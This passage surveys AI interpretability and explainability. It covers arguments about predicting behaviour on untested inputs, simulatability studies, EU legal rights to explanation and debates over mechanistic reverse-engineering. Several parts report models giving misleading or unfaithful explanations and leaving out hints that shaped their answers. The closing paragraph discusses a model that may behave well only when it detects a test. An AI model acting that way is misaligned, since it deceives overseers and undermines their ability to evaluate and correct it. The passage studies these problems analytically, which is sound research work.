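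Whether a prediction or description is enough depends largely on how closely it has to match the system's behaviour. For example, ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS scores may have attributed an effect of age to race. Judging whether COMPAS discriminates requires an explanation that still holds when race and age vary separately.

### Safety on untested inputs

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that safety often requires more than a good record or explanations of single outputs. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

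1. To use a system safely when the stakes are high, people have to anticipate how it will respond to new inputs.
2. They usually can't test every possible input.
3. Methods such as LIME explain particular outputs, and combining their results does not produce an account of how the whole system works.
4. People who know how a system's parts work together can anticipate its responses to new inputs and intervene on it.
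5. Therefore, people need this knowledge, at least as a supplement to testing.

Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that ordinary reliability tests could not have predicted this. Researchers also found units in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to understand. A similar fault would be dangerous in a system that scanned airport luggage for weapons.

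The second premise is true. If a loan application has 20 entries with 10 possible values each, there are 10²⁰ possible applications, and testing a million of them per second would take about three million years. But the bank doesn't need to test them all. It could let the model score only applicants who resemble those in its records and send the rest to an employee. The tested cases would then be a better guide to the cases the model scores. The makers of a public chatbot have much less control over its inputs, because users choose them.

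Networks A and B support the fourth premise. Both have a perfect record on inputs of 0 and 1. Someone who knows that A adds up its inputs and then subtracts twice any excess over 1 can work out that it will return 3 − 4 = −1 for (3, 0), whereas B returns 3. No one could have predicted this difference from their shared record.

CLIP is less clear evidence that we need to examine a model's units. Anyone could have discovered its mistake by sticking a label on an apple. Kästner and Crook reply that seeing which part of the image mattered would not explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the apple. That is true, but it could have been enough to warn an operator. Knowing about the units is more helpful for suggesting tests that no one has thought of, such as trying labels in other languages or handwriting.

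The fourth premise also assumes that the account of the mechanism is correct for new inputs. Friedman and colleagues' simplified networks matched the originals on familiar data but diverged on some unfamiliar data, so an incomplete account can fail in the cases that tests don't cover.

Kästner and Crook's best example of a successful analysis is Chris Olah and colleagues' work on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Olah's team found a circuit for detecting curves that spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. To check their account of how it works, they built an artificial version by setting the weights by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. This is strong evidence for their account, but curve detection is a small part of what the network does. If safety required an equally good account of every part of a large model, no one could yet use a large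 model safely when the stakes were high.

Kästner and Crook's requirement is slightly less strict than this. They say fairly abstract descriptions may sometimes be enough, discoveries about one model may carry over to others, and an understanding of the whole system may not be relevant in some uses. They also suggest that slow analysis could be an advantage, because requiring developers to explain a system before it is used would give politicians and the public time to respond. Their argument gives developers of high-stakes systems good reason to look for evidence about untested inputs, but it makes a weaker case that this evidence must always come from an account of the whole mechanism.

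### Using explanations to predict

Researchers can measure directly whether an explanation helps people anticipate a model's behaviour. Zachary Lipton, whom Zerilli cites, called a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Networks A and B are simulatable in this sense. Researchers now also use the word for explanations that help someone predict a model's outputs, whether or not the person follows the model's own steps. A typical test works like this:

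1. Ask a model a question, and record its answer and its explanation.
2. Write altered versions of the question.
3. Have a person or another model predict the first model's answers to these versions, once with the explanation and once without it.
4. Compare the predictions with the answers the first model actually gives.

If the predictor gets 70 of 100 answers right without the explanations and 79 right with them, the explanations have removed 9 of its 30 errors. The questions have to be altered because an explanation often reveals the answer to the original question.

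Yanda Chen and colleagues illustrate the method in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023). Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly and gives the explanation that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers that they can't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though both answers are correct. Chen and colleagues found that the explanations of the language models they tested often misled readers in this way, and that more plausible explanations did not mislead them less often.

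Harry Mayne and colleagues report more encouraging results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They tested 18 models on 7,000 altered questions about health, business and ethics. The models' explanations of their own answers produced 11% to 37% of the possible improvement in predictions. These explanations helped more than those from other models, including stronger ones. However, 5% to 15% of them were seriously misleading.

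Researchers can also test whether a model's explanation leaves out something that affected its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hint wasn't mentioned, someone reading the reasoning would have had no reason to expect a different answer without it.

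In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained two versions of GPT-4o to choose between options, such as loans or flats, by giving particular weights to their attributes. This meant the researchers knew what a correct explanation of the choices would be. They did not tell the models the weights, but the models could report them with some accuracy when asked, and further training improved the reports. A bank could find such reports useful, but they describe how a model's choices depend on the options' attributes, not how its units produce those choices.

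A high score in a simulatability test has the same limitation. It is evidence that an explanation contains correct information about a model's input-output mapping, at least for questions like those in the test, but not that the model reached its answers in the way the explanation describes. For example, Haiku says that it carries the 1 when it adds 36 and 59. This explanation would help someone predict every sum that Haiku gets right, although Haiku seems to add in a different way.

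A low score is also hard to interpret, because a correct explanation may be too complicated for the predictor to use. For example, a human predictor would probably get very little help from the full set of a large network's weights.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe what their own internal features represent and how changes to their activations would affect their outputs. A model generally explained its own computations better than another model did. An explanation that correctly predicts the effects of internal changes is better evidence about a mechanism than one that predicts only answers to new questions.

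### The right to an explanation

People in the European Union have a legal right to an explanation of some automated decisions, so judges have had to decide what satisfies that right. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case from Vienna that closely resembles that of the rejected loan applicant.

A mobile phone company refused a woman, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet sent her a score that indicated very good credit and said it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting". An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought Dun & Bradstreet should disclose, among other things, the data it had used, the value it gave to each factor and the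 mathematical formula.

The CJEU held that CK had a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It ruled that a company does not meet this standard merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step in detail. So the bank could not satisfy the rejected applicant by sending her the printout of weights that Erasmus and colleagues would count as an explanation.

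The judges suggested that a company could instead tell people how far different personal data would have changed the result. A bank can answer this what-if question about inputs by running the model on altered applications. Although the judgment refers to the functioning of "the mechanism involved", it does not require a mechanistic explanation in the philosophers' sense.

The word "actually" still limits how far an explanation can be simplified. A surrogate model that identified the wrong facts would be concise and intelligible, but it would not describe the principles the company applied. The judges also tied the right to a person's ability to contest a decision, which is a reason to doubt Babic and colleagues' claim that what really matters to people is a right to a justification. If the bank has recorded the applicant's income incorrectly, she won't discover the mistake from an argument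 that its lending policy is fair.

Companies may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to the Swiss banking-law centre CDBF, the ruling allows a court or authority to see the protected information and weigh the interests involved. The court or authority may therefore see more than the applicant does.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act creates a second right. It entitles people significantly affected by decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

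It is uncertain whether a loan applicant can already use this right. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Article 86 was not postponed. But Article 86 applies only to systems that count as high-risk, and the AI Omnibus, a law passed that summer, postponed the rules for classifying and regulating systems like the bank's until 2 December 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The right that the CJEU interpreted comes from the older General Data Protection Regulation and does not depend on these dates.

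### How much to reverse-engineer

Interpretability researchers disagree about how much they need to understand about a network. Some want to reverse-engineer networks completely, while others prefer to judge methods by how well they help people predict and control models.

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, hoped for something like a brain scan for AI models and wanted interpretability to reliably detect most of their problems by 2027. A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that systems this complex are unlikely to have explanations short enough for people to grasp. They recommended starting with patterns across the whole network that correspond to high-level concepts, and working down from there.

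Andy Zou and colleagues had already developed methods of this kind under the name "representation engineering", and presented them as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability. Kästner and Crook think these methods are a form of mechanistic interpretability, because they apply the term to any systematic search for a system's working parts, including patterns spread over many units. The dispute is partly about what to call the research and partly about how detailed a useful account has to be.

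Experiments at Google DeepMind gave some support to critics of the detailed approach. In March 2025, its interpretability team reported that simple linear probes detected harmful requests better than probes that used sparse autoencoder features, including on unfamiliar data. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues on that team announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. They now preferred to pick a problem that matters for safety, measure progress on a related task, and try simple methods first. Nanda had earlier led the analysis of modular addition, which is still one of the most complete accounts of a trained network.

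Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that understanding a mechanism is especially valuable when different hypotheses about a model predict the same behaviour. He and his colleagues had recently trained small language models with most weights at zero, which made their circuits much simpler. They could trace how one of these models matched the closing quotation mark, single or double, to the one that opened a piece of text. But such models take a lot of compute to train, and they had not yet found a way to make them large without losing some of this simplicity.

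DeepMind's result is a good reason to use the linear probe for detecting harmful requests, because it did better at that task. The result also counts against assuming that a more detailed decomposition will always generalise better. But the probe's score measures only how well it performed. If harmful requests in the tests tended to contain certain words, the probe might be detecting those words, and its users would need further tests to find out.

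Gao's argument applies most clearly to a model that behaves well in every safety test. It may behave well in general, or only when something in the input indicates a test. More tests of the same kind can't distinguish these hypotheses, because both predict good behaviour in every test. Before Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers found and suppressed representations related to being tested. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests. The researchers didn't have to reverse-engineer the whole model to learn this. However, the experiment can rule out the second hypothesis only if they found every representation the model uses to detect a test.
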